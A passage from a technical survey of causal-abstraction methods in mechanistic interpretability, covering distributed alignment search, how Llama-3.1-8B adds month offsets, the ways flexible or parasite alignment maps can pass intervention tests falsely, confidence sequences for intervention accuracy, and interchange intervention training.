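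On the benchmark's simpler multiple-choice task, with the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, a full DAS search took 510 minutes and averaged 89.6% IIA over the position and label variables. DAS guided by PLOT took 25 minutes and averaged 87.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the position variable, which fell from 92.2% to 88.1%. Chang and colleagues also reached 86.1% without learning a rotation, by matching and combining standard statistical directions (principal components). Since guided DAS is about twenty times faster and loses about two points, it seems a good choice when there are many hypotheses to test, with a full search kept for the ones that matter.

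### Finding the inputs for which a hypothesis holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a site holds a noisy version of the variable, or that the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. The 2021 study of BERT looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap worked. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this idea to repair the hypothesis.

The method keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly, and finds a candidate site with DAS or a simpler swap. It then builds a graph in which each input is a point, and connects two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. A large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected becomes a "bucket". A classifier is then trained to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the division holds beyond the original sample.

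Their clearest example is a GPT-2 model trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is true half the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis, that a site in layer 7 held the final answer, and got an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into one bucket where "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃, and another where it was true, so the answer was always true.

We would expect this pattern if the site held only o₃. Swaps within the first bucket work because the answer there is just o₃, and swaps within the second work trivially because o₃ cannot change the answer. Swaps between the buckets often fail. If the three o's are independent, a site with only o₃ would agree with the crude hypothesis on 81% of all pairs, close to the score Li and colleagues found. To repair the algorithm, they added "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable. DAS then found a nearly perfect site for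 it at a position a few tokens later, and another round of the same procedure identified o₁. They knew the true formula, but for a language model doing an ordinary task, someone still has to look at the buckets and think of the missing variable.

### Training without hand-made answers

Training DAS requires the right answer for every swap. Researchers get these answers from an executable algorithm that they write before studying the model. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the test uses only the algorithm's answers, not its inner workings. Their method replaces the algorithm with two simpler inputs, a list of possible answers (one for each value of the variable) and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

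For example, a prompt asks what colour coconuts are and labels the options X, C, P and A, with brown second. The list is those four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take over the source's position. If the model favours the fourth option on the source question, it should answer A on the coconut question after the swap. The target comes from the model's own probabilities, so the researcher does not need the correct answers and can pair prompts at random. Training a subspace then works much as in DAS, and the two methods performed about equally on the multiple-choice task with the same data and training budget.

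The choice of training target matters when the model is wrong. On 111 pairs whose source question Gemma-2-2B had answered incorrectly, swapping the subspace trained on the model's own answers carried the wrong answer over to the base 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The model's own answers are the right target for explaining what the model computes, because when it makes a mistake, the answer it stores is the wrong one.

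The fixed list also makes it possible to request an answer without a source prompt. Muratore and Mathis trained a small linear controller together with the subspace. It takes the difference between the requested probabilities and the model's current ones, expressed as log-odds, and converts it into an edit within the subspace:

edit = G · [log-odds(requested) − log-odds(current)]

Here G is a learned matrix, and the researchers limit the edit to roughly the size of change that ordinary swaps produce. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. For the carry in addition problems, it did so only 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

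The 94.8% does not measure how well the method locates the variable, because the same kind of controller reached 83.9% in a subspace built from principal components, which the researchers had chosen without reference to the variable. It reached 81.7% in a DAS subspace. Another test shows that the model can also reach an answer without the subspace. When the base question had digits as labels, the model followed the source's position in fewer than half of the swaps, although it answered 95% of such questions correctly. The lists are also not always easy to write. For the carry, the researcher needs the sum both with and without it, and so has to solve the problem first.

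### How Llama finds the month six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to choose between two explanations of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" One is that Llama represents the months in a circle, starts at August and moves halfway round to February. The other is that it adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. The first was a natural guess because earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle. Small transformers trained to add and wrap around, as on a clock, also compute with circles.

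The model's errors are already evidence against the circle. For offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. On a circle, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step.

To find where the computation happens, the researchers trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, with 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing in each case. The variables were the starting concept, the offset and the answer. For instance, if the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April", swapping the starting month should give two months after October, which is December. They tried every layer at the last token of the prompt, and the best results all pointed to layer 18:

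| Task | Starting concept, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Right after this MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, so the MLP seems to take the two inputs and output a result. In plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate, perhaps because the model had already begun to combine them.

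These scores are consistent with both explanations, since both involve a month, an offset and an answer. But the MLP should output 14 under one explanation and February under the other. To test which it outputs, Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of the relevant subspace from a run on "six months after August" into a run on an ordinary sum. If the subspace held February, the model might output a month or a 2. In more than 60% of such swaps it output the full sum, such as 14, and it never output a month. That figure includes cases in which the model, for unexplained reasons, output 114 instead of 14. The subspace also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

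The swap also worked in the other direction. For example, putting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. Accuracy on these swaps was close to the model's normal accuracy on months. Across the three cyclic tasks, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. The months experiments are strong evidence for the addition account because the two subspaces came from separate training runs, neither of which included swaps between tasks.

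Probes did find the circle at the token for the starting month or day, in all layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, well after the MLP in layer 18 had combined the inputs.

The researchers then asked how the model represents 14. They trained probes on plain addition to read a number n as an angle on a circle, 2πn/T, for different periods T. With T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same angle, so the angle gives the last digit. With T = 2, it gives odd or even. Several angles together identify a number more precisely than one can. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and the same circles appeared in questions about months, hours and weekdays. The researchers also tried to steer the answers by changing the angles. For "four months after March", changing the angles from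 those for 7 to those for 6 should turn July into June. This worked on average across all the tasks, but it needed circles ten times their normal size and failed on some individual prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the swaps.

Finally, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output falls largely within the addition subspace, and found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP. Each responds periodically to the sum, with one of the six periods, and writes to the circle with the same period. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of them multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other. For example, one combines a signal for hours that are multiples of five with a signal for offsets such as 1, 6 and 11. Switching off all 28 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 24.1% on addition, and from 81.3% to 36.8% on months with offsets of up to 12. When they switched off all the other neurons in that MLP,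 accuracy was 86.4% on addition and 77.8% on months.

The account fits weekdays less well. Moving results between weekdays and addition gave consistent answers only if Monday counted as 5, a numbering the researchers adopted after seeing the pattern. In the steering experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. Many of the errors arise in that last step. When Llama answered a months question incorrectly, swapping the result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of attempts. One such question was "twenty months after October", for which the correct sum is 30.

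## Why passing the intervention test is not enough

The best evidence that Llama adds ordinary numbers to answer questions about months came from swaps between tasks, which distributed alignment search (DAS) had never trained on. Many claims rest on weaker evidence, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one alignment map on the same kind of swaps that trained it. Two recent papers show how this score can be high when the network does not carry out the algorithm. The map may be flexible enough to do the computation itself, or it may join two normally unrelated parts of the network.

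### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

DAS learns a rotation of the hidden state, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Any reversible function could serve as the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow all of them, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

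- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer (injectivity), so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it (surjectivity). No real input has to produce that state.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
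- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy injectivity if we ignore rounding. Surjectivity can fail in theory, because a language model with a large vocabulary may have tokens that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The network that adds three digits illustrates the proof. It computes a + b and then adds c, but suppose we want it to pass the test for the rival algorithm, which computes b + c first. We choose a map that turns each hidden state into coordinates that each contain a code for the whole input. The base input (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and the source input (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457). We then let the first coordinate stand for b + c, which the rules allow because the code determines b + c.

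Swapping the first coordinate gives (457, 123). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state the map turns it back into. The rival algorithm predicts 5 + 7 + 1 = 13, so we pick a state from which the network outputs 13, which surjectivity guarantees exists. We do the same for every other pair of inputs, using a new state each time so that the map stays reversible, and the IIA is 100%. If we wanted the network to pass the test for a + b instead, we would map (457, 123) back to a state from which it outputs 12.

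The map therefore contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to convert a state into an output. The test would give the same result for any other algorithm that adds three digits.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists does not show that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, built from reversible neural networks, and measured IIA on examples held back from training.

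The main language task was indirect object identification. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Replacing its value with the value from a source sentence where the giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi".

The researchers tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, none of these models can do the task, but the non-linear map still reached 100% IIA at every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, yet the most complex map scored close to 100% at every step they checked, including before training began. A linear map came near 100% only in the fully trained model. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that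 the network can already solve the task.

The pattern was similar for small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. In untrained networks, the most complex map exceeded 80% IIA on this task, which has two possible answers. In trained networks, an earlier finding was that IIA with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the separate result for each pair was no longer easy to find there. That drop disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

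Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm, though. One algorithm for the same task starts by copying the first object into a variable, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. A map trained on only 1,000 examples reached 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it got no higher than 55%, even on the training set. The map in the proof relies on extreme memorisation, which a map of limited size can't always achieve.

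Memorisation also seems to explain the perfect scores on untrained language models. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but the non-linear map was still perfect on the trained one. The DAS alignment for Alpaca with random weights also failed on new prompts.

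### Whether to allow non-linear maps

A rotation cannot hold a table of answers, so restricting the map to rotations rules out the construction in the proof. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. If the network stores a variable in some other way, the search will fail, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the variable is absent. This creates the non-linear representation dilemma, because a more flexible map could find the variable but might also appear to find variables in networks that don't have them.

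How much this matters depends on how networks store information. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols use clearly non-linear representations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, however, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in pretrained language models. Some features need several dimensions, but a linear method can handle those by rotating the activations and swapping several coordinates together. The lack of known non-linear cases in language models is weak support for linear maps, since most searches have used linear tools and would have missed non-linear representations.

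One could also prefer the linear map because its IIA rises during training roughly as the model learns the task, while the complex map scores the same throughout. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Research on probes ran into the same problem, since a complex probe can learn a property the network never uses. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is linear.

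### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only two directions in the hidden state. A discriminating direction separates inputs by some property, and moving the hidden state along a steering direction changes some output. A parasite feature combines these directions, so the property appears to control the output even though the network never connects the property to the output.

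Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". We add a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs don't change. We then propose an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

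Some made-up numbers show how this can pass. Let the first coordinate be the new neuron and the second be the model's own direction for verb number, where negative values lead to "is" and positive ones to "are". Both subjects are singular, so the man is at (−1, −0.5) and the woman at (1, −0.5). We swap the reading along the diagonal between the axes, v = (1, 1)/√2. With the man as base and the woman as source, the new state is

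h′ = (−1, −0.5) + [v · (2, 0)] v = (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The second coordinate is now positive, and the model writes "are". With the woman as base and the man as source, the state becomes (0, −1.5) and the model writes "is". The absurd algorithm predicts both results. The two inputs differed in a neuron that affects nothing, and the swap moved that difference into a direction that does affect the verb. Real models do not have a neuron like this, but they do have directions that separate sentences by gender and may not affect the choice of verb.

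A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which was v in this example. A general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h′ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

Let d be the discriminating direction and s the steering direction, and suppose they are at right angles. We can then read along d and write along d + λs, where λ can be as large as we like. A swap between the two groups of inputs has to push every state past the steering threshold. A swap within one group must not push any state across it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever

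gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × margin)

The gap is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, the spread is the largest difference within a group along d, max is the largest absolute reading along s, and the margin is the smallest distance from zero along d in either group. For example, suppose masculine subjects read between −1 and −0.9 along d and feminine ones between 0.9 and 1, so the margin is 0.9 and the spread is 0.1. Suppose also that all readings for verb number lie between −3 and −2, and the verb becomes plural above 1. The gap is then 1, and λ can be anything between 4/1.8 ≈ 2.2 and 1/0.1 = 10. If λ is 3, putting a feminine source into a masculine base raises the number reading by at least 5.4, which moves the lowest possible state, at −3, to at least 2.4.

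This condition doesn't require gender to have any connection with verbs. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but it requires the groups to be much further apart. A rotation cannot amplify a small difference, so the margin alone has to exceed max + threshold.

They then tried the absurd algorithm on real models. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the hidden state, applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of those two. In Pythia-1B, which handles gender and number well, the swaps strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs on held-out sentences. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, they made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a plain rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation did slightly better than the more flexible map, so restricting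 the map to rotations is not enough to avoid the problem.

This experiment shows only that the models can be made to change the verb according to gender. The researchers had trained the map to leave the verb unchanged in swaps between two subjects of the same gender. On ordinary text, the models write "is" for both men and women, so checking the algorithm without swaps would be enough to reject it. A parasite is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

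### The carry in two-digit addition

The carry digit is such a case. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and the benchmark *MIB* proposed that it might do so using a carry, but no carry could be located using rotations. To test the hypothesis, we can use 27 + 64 = 91 as the base, where the carry is 1, and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, where the carry is 0. If we put the source's carry into the base, the tens digit should drop by one, making the answer 81.

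With the slightly more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made these swaps work, best of all in layer 20. This is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry there, stored in a form that rotations miss, because the same kind of map also worked with wrong values for the carry. Using the same layer and the same information about the carry, they trained maps to change the answer by some number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. When n is 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88, though no sensible way of adding makes a carry worth 3. The maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every n.

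The researchers also moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The prompts with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay where the answer does not change. The regions where the answer goes up or down by ten lay along the perpendicular diagonal. In the same plot for subject-verb agreement, the singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones.

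Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they removed random two-dimensional subspaces. Llama can evidently add without the original subspace. The researchers call this strong evidence that the subspace is unused, but not proof, because other studies have found that language models can compensate for the loss of a component they normally use. Accuracy was also about two and a half standard deviations below the random-subspace average (the standard deviation was 0.13 points), so the subspace may contribute slightly.

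These results don't rule out a carry, since Llama could store one non-linearly. But the study of months and weekdays gives another reason for doubt. There, the same model's answer to ordinary additions was already available after layer 18, two layers before the best site for the supposed carry. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Earlier disputes about subspaces and uniqueness

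Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024. In their version, the discriminating direction has no effect on the output, and the steering direction is dormant, meaning it does not vary between ordinary inputs but changes the output if an intervention moves the state along it. Swapping along a direction between the two has the same effect as the gender swap above. They considered the result unfaithful because it depends on a part of the hidden state that the rest of the network does not use.

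In a reply the same year, Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine variable can partly lie there too. The layer with two neurons, n₁ and n₂, from the account of DAS illustrates this. Its output depends only on n₁, but S = a + b lies along the diagonal between n₁ and n₂, so any clean swap of S also changes n₂. It would be odd to deny that the layer contains S just because later layers ignore n₂, although whether they use S as a variable is a separate question. Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.

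Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat this illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. On their account, combining the discriminating and steering directions is unfaithful because the two operate independently in the model. The network may still use the discriminating direction elsewhere. For instance, it may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" without using it for verbs. The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs. This account avoids the objection from Wu and colleagues, but independence is hard to define for a neural network, and the paper defines it only informally. They suggest two signs of independence: the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, or moving along one does not affect where the threshold lies on the other. Independence is easy to judge for gender and verb number but harder for a carry and a tens digit, which are related in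 arithmetic, so the argument there depends on the experiments.

Méloux and colleagues raised a different problem in 2025 when they showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several of its subspaces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that even a fixed network and a fixed high-level model can have more than one alignment map. Having several fits is sometimes harmless, as with the two compatible algorithms for Alpaca's price task. It is a problem when the algorithms' intermediate steps conflict, as a + b and b + c do. Parasite features add to the number of possible fits, but uniqueness would not rule them out, because the only alignment that fitted a network could still be a parasite.

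### What the available checks can catch

Testing on new inputs is the best protection against a map that has memorised its answers, but it matters what is new about them. The maps for untrained models passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. Parasites can pass even this test. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment in Llama. Swapping the topic of "the breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "the concert was impressive and rewarding" was supposed to make the model call the review negative. The test sentences used only nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, yet the swaps still raised the odds of the intended answer over the other 37-fold on average. The model has real directions for topic and sentiment, and both generalise to new words, but topic does not control sentiment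 in the model.

For parasites, it helps more to try the same method on hypotheses that are certainly wrong, as the researchers did when they made a carry worth 3. If the false hypotheses score as high as the real one, the score is not evidence for the real one. This needs no new theory and works with any kind of map, though someone has to think of false hypotheses that are about as hard to fit as the real one. Restricting the map reduces the number of parasites it can express, but may also hide real variables. Plotting the effects of interventions shows a parasite most directly, but is practical only when the map uses about two dimensions. Ablation works in any number of dimensions, but only if the model can do the task, so the researchers could not use it for the rule about gender and verbs.

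There is also a purely statistical weakness in many reported scores. Researchers often run a few thousand swaps, look at the results as they come in, and stop when the picture seems clear. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of swaps in advance, so it can be too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. One can then stop at any time. In the simplest version, the interval after n swaps extends

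√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ / π²n²

on either side of the observed average, where δ is the allowed probability of error. After 5,000 swaps this is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for an interval that permits only one look.

A second version gives a much narrower interval when nearly all swaps succeed. For each possible value of the true average, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value, and it rules the value out once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold (for 95% confidence). For one compressed image classifier, this version needed 64 swaps to certify at least 90% agreement with the original network, while the simple version needed 1,141.

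The method also requires researchers to state which interventions their score averages over, and this can matter far more than the sampling error. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with smaller versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped every remaining unit with probability p, in both networks, and checked whether they still gave the same answer:

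| How the smaller network was made | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Reporting only the left-hand column would make all three look like faithful simplifications. Someone who tries many layers or subspaces and reports the best one also needs wider confidence intervals, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed probability of error by the number of layers or subspaces tried.

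Asiaee says explicitly that the method solves a problem of estimation, not identification. It can establish that a score would hold up over many more swaps of the same kind, but not that the network works as the algorithm describes. The maps that made a carry worth 3 would easily pass this check because their true accuracy is high.

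## Training a network to follow a given causal model

We can choose an algorithm first and train a network to carry it out, instead of searching a trained network for one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses interchange interventions to train the network. IIT fixes in advance where a variable should be stored and changes the network until it is stored there, whereas distributed alignment search freezes the network and looks for where it stores the variable.

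### One training step

The method works as follows:

1. Write a high-level model that solves the task, and assign each of its variables to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
2. Pick a base and a source input, and perform the same interchange intervention in both models.
3. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's, which serves as the counterfactual label.
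4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the difference. Weights below the swapped site get two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run.

The network must also answer ordinary inputs correctly, so the full loss has two parts. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives it as L_task + λL_IIT, which we can write out as

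L = Σ_b ℓ(N(b), y_b) + λ Σ_{b,s} ℓ(N_{V←s}(b), H_{V←s}(b))

Here N is the network, H is the high-level model, y_b is the correct answer for the base b, and ℓ measures the error. The subscript V←s means that the variable V, or the group of neurons assigned to it, takes the value it has on the source s. The number λ sets the weight of the swaps.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate a step with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 is true and 0 is false:

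h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. The high-level model has two variables, V₁ = x₁ and V₂ = x₂, which the neurons h₁ and h₂ should represent. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping V₁ makes both variables 1, so the answer should be "true". But the network combines 0.45 from the source with 0.5 from the base and outputs −0.05, which means "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

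The published weight changes fit a logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1. An output of −0.05 gives "true" a probability of 0.49, so the error is 0.51, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives a basic step of 0.051. The constant rises by this amount, from −1 to −0.949. The weight from x₁ to h₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.501 because x₁ was 1 in the source run. The weight from x₂ to h₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.551 because x₂ was 1 in the base run. The output weights on h₁ and h₂ rise from 1 to about 1.02 and 1.03. After these changes, the same swap gives an output of about 0.13, all 32 swaps succeed, and the network's answers without swaps are still right.

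If the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The model can also be a causal abstraction when the loss is positive, and in the example the loss is still positive after the step. Flexible maps that can fit any algorithm are also less of a concern here, because the map is a list of neurons chosen before training and cannot store a table of answers.

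### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with ordinary training and two other ways of using the same high-level model. Multi-task training attaches a probe to the chosen site and updates the network to reduce the probe's errors, so that the probe can read the variable there. Data augmentation swaps parts of the inputs instead of hidden states and uses the high-level model to label the new examples.

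The first task used four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer: 0–3 meant top right, 4–6 bottom left and 7–9 bottom right. The training set left out certain digits in certain corners, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test set used these missing combinations. The network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with a separate quarter of an early layer assigned to each digit's identity.

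| Training | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| IIT without swaps between corners | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row explains much of the improvement. In the full version, the researchers also moved hidden states between corners, assuming that all four corners represent digits in the same way. A 2 from the bottom left could therefore appear at the top right, which gave the network practice on the missing combinations. Without these swaps, IIT was useless on the test set. Data augmentation that moved images between corners came within about three points of IIT, so most of the accuracy gain seems to come from the assumption about corners rather than from swapping hidden states as such.

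In the second task, a network was given a command and a map of a grid, and had to output the actions that would take an agent to the right object. The researchers assigned parts of the network to the object's size, colour, shape, and horizontal and vertical distance. On commands with an unfamiliar combination of size and shape, such as "small cylinder", the network got 42% of action sequences right with ordinary training, 39% with multi-task training, 66% with IIT, and 75% with IIT and multi-task training together. On unfamiliar colour combinations, multi-task training did slightly better than IIT, at 77% against 74%. When the object lay in a direction missing from the training set, even the combined method got only 15% right.

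The third task was the natural language inference task from the 2021 study. The researchers trained BERT to store one intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. With the variable in layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA came close to 100%. Data augmentation also gave perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. This is the clearest evidence for what the causal objective adds, because both networks solved the task but only the one trained with swaps had the intended internal structure.

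### Computation outside the assigned parts

IIT never intervenes on parts of the network that have no variable assigned to them, so those parts can still affect the answer. Suppose the high-level model computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three neurons, A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x, with only A assigned to a variable. B and C always add up to 2, so replacing A's value with its value from another input always gives the output the high-level model predicts. But doing the same to B alone changes the output.

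Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, identified this problem and added a third loss, which penalises the network if swapping an unassigned part changes the answer. They call this strict IIT. On their 16 main tasks, transformers trained with ordinary IIT passed every swap test on assigned parts, but unassigned parts often affected the output. With strict IIT, this effect nearly disappeared when they tested it with swaps or by setting parts to their average values. It returned when they set parts to zero, a cruder intervention that often takes a network outside its normal range.

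Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to build 86 small transformers with known algorithms, so that researchers can check whether interpretability methods find the right answer. This may be the most natural use of the technique, because here the researcher knows the algorithm.

### Explaining a classifier in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of training to tie written explanations to the decisions of multimodal classifiers, which assign a label to an image and a text together. A separate language model can easily write a convincing reason for the label that has little to do with how the classifier chose it.

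The classifier stays frozen. Its encoder turns the image and text into a vector c, and its head, a small network, turns c into a label. The explainer has four parts:

- An adapter converts c into the first input vector for GPT-2 small, an early language model.
- GPT-2 writes the explanation.
- An aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary across all positions, and converts the total into a vector of the same size as c.
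- A second head, with the same design as the first, predicts the label from that vector.

The loss is the sum of four terms. The first trains GPT-2 to imitate reference explanations, and the second trains the second head to match the first head's probabilities. For the third, the IIT loss, each step swaps a random 20% of the neurons between two inputs in both heads and trains the second head to match the first after the swap. The fourth makes the two heads' weights more similar. The original head serves as the high-level model, so nobody has to write one. After training, only the adapter and GPT-2 are needed.

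The researchers tested four classifiers on three datasets: e-SNLI-VE (judging whether a picture supports a sentence), Hateful Memes, and VQA-X (questions about pictures). People wrote the reference explanations, except those for the memes, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked. To measure faithfulness, they changed c until the classifier's label flipped and checked whether the explainer's label flipped too. The final score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produced a usable output.

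CAuSE outscored versions that lacked the IIT and weight-matching terms in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Three of those wins were by less than 1.5 points, and all runs used a single random seed. Some of the large gains came from more usable outputs rather than better agreement. For one classifier on memes, the combined score was 53, compared with 18 when training on explanations alone. The share of usable outputs rose from 10% to 50%, but agreement among them fell from 83% to 55%. Two human raters found CAuSE's explanations for one classifier slightly more relevant than the simplest version's (2.49 against 2.29 out of 5), but less fluent (2.79 against 3.09).

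The faithfulness score compares only labels, so it cannot show that the stated reason is the real one. When a classifier answered "yes" to "Is a storm going on?", CAuSE explained the answer as "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. That is plausible, but confirming it would require changing the picture's colours and checking whether the answer changes. In another case, CAuSE correctly reported that a classifier had labelled an antisemitic meme offensive, but gave stereotypes about Muslims as the reason.

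The design allows such errors because the swaps take place in the two heads, after the encoder has processed the picture and text. The aggregator also takes GPT-2's word scores as input rather than the finished sentence, so information can reach the second head without appearing in the explanation. The results support the claim that CAuSE's labels track the classifier's decision, but they are much weaker evidence about the reasons for it.

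### What the method needs in advance

IIT requires a suitable causal model from the start, and it will train a network to follow a wrong model as readily as a right one. Esponera and Cinà (2025) stress this point in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. They trained networks to predict blood glucose in virtual diabetes patients, using a medical simulator with 13 variables as the causal model. The simulator's feedback loops did not fit the method, so they removed some terms. IIT then gave a lower average error than ordinary training at all four prediction times, from 30 to 120 minutes after a meal, although the two sets of results overlapped. But the simplified simulator no longer fully reflected how glucose behaves in patients. When they restored the missing terms, none of the four network designs improved with IIT on every measure at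 every prediction time.

Even when the causal model is correct, its variables must be matched to suitable layers of the network. In the digit task, layers near the output did not work, and BERT did worse when the variable was in its first few layers. Sometimes training fails altogether. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used strict IIT to train transformers on 30 more programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

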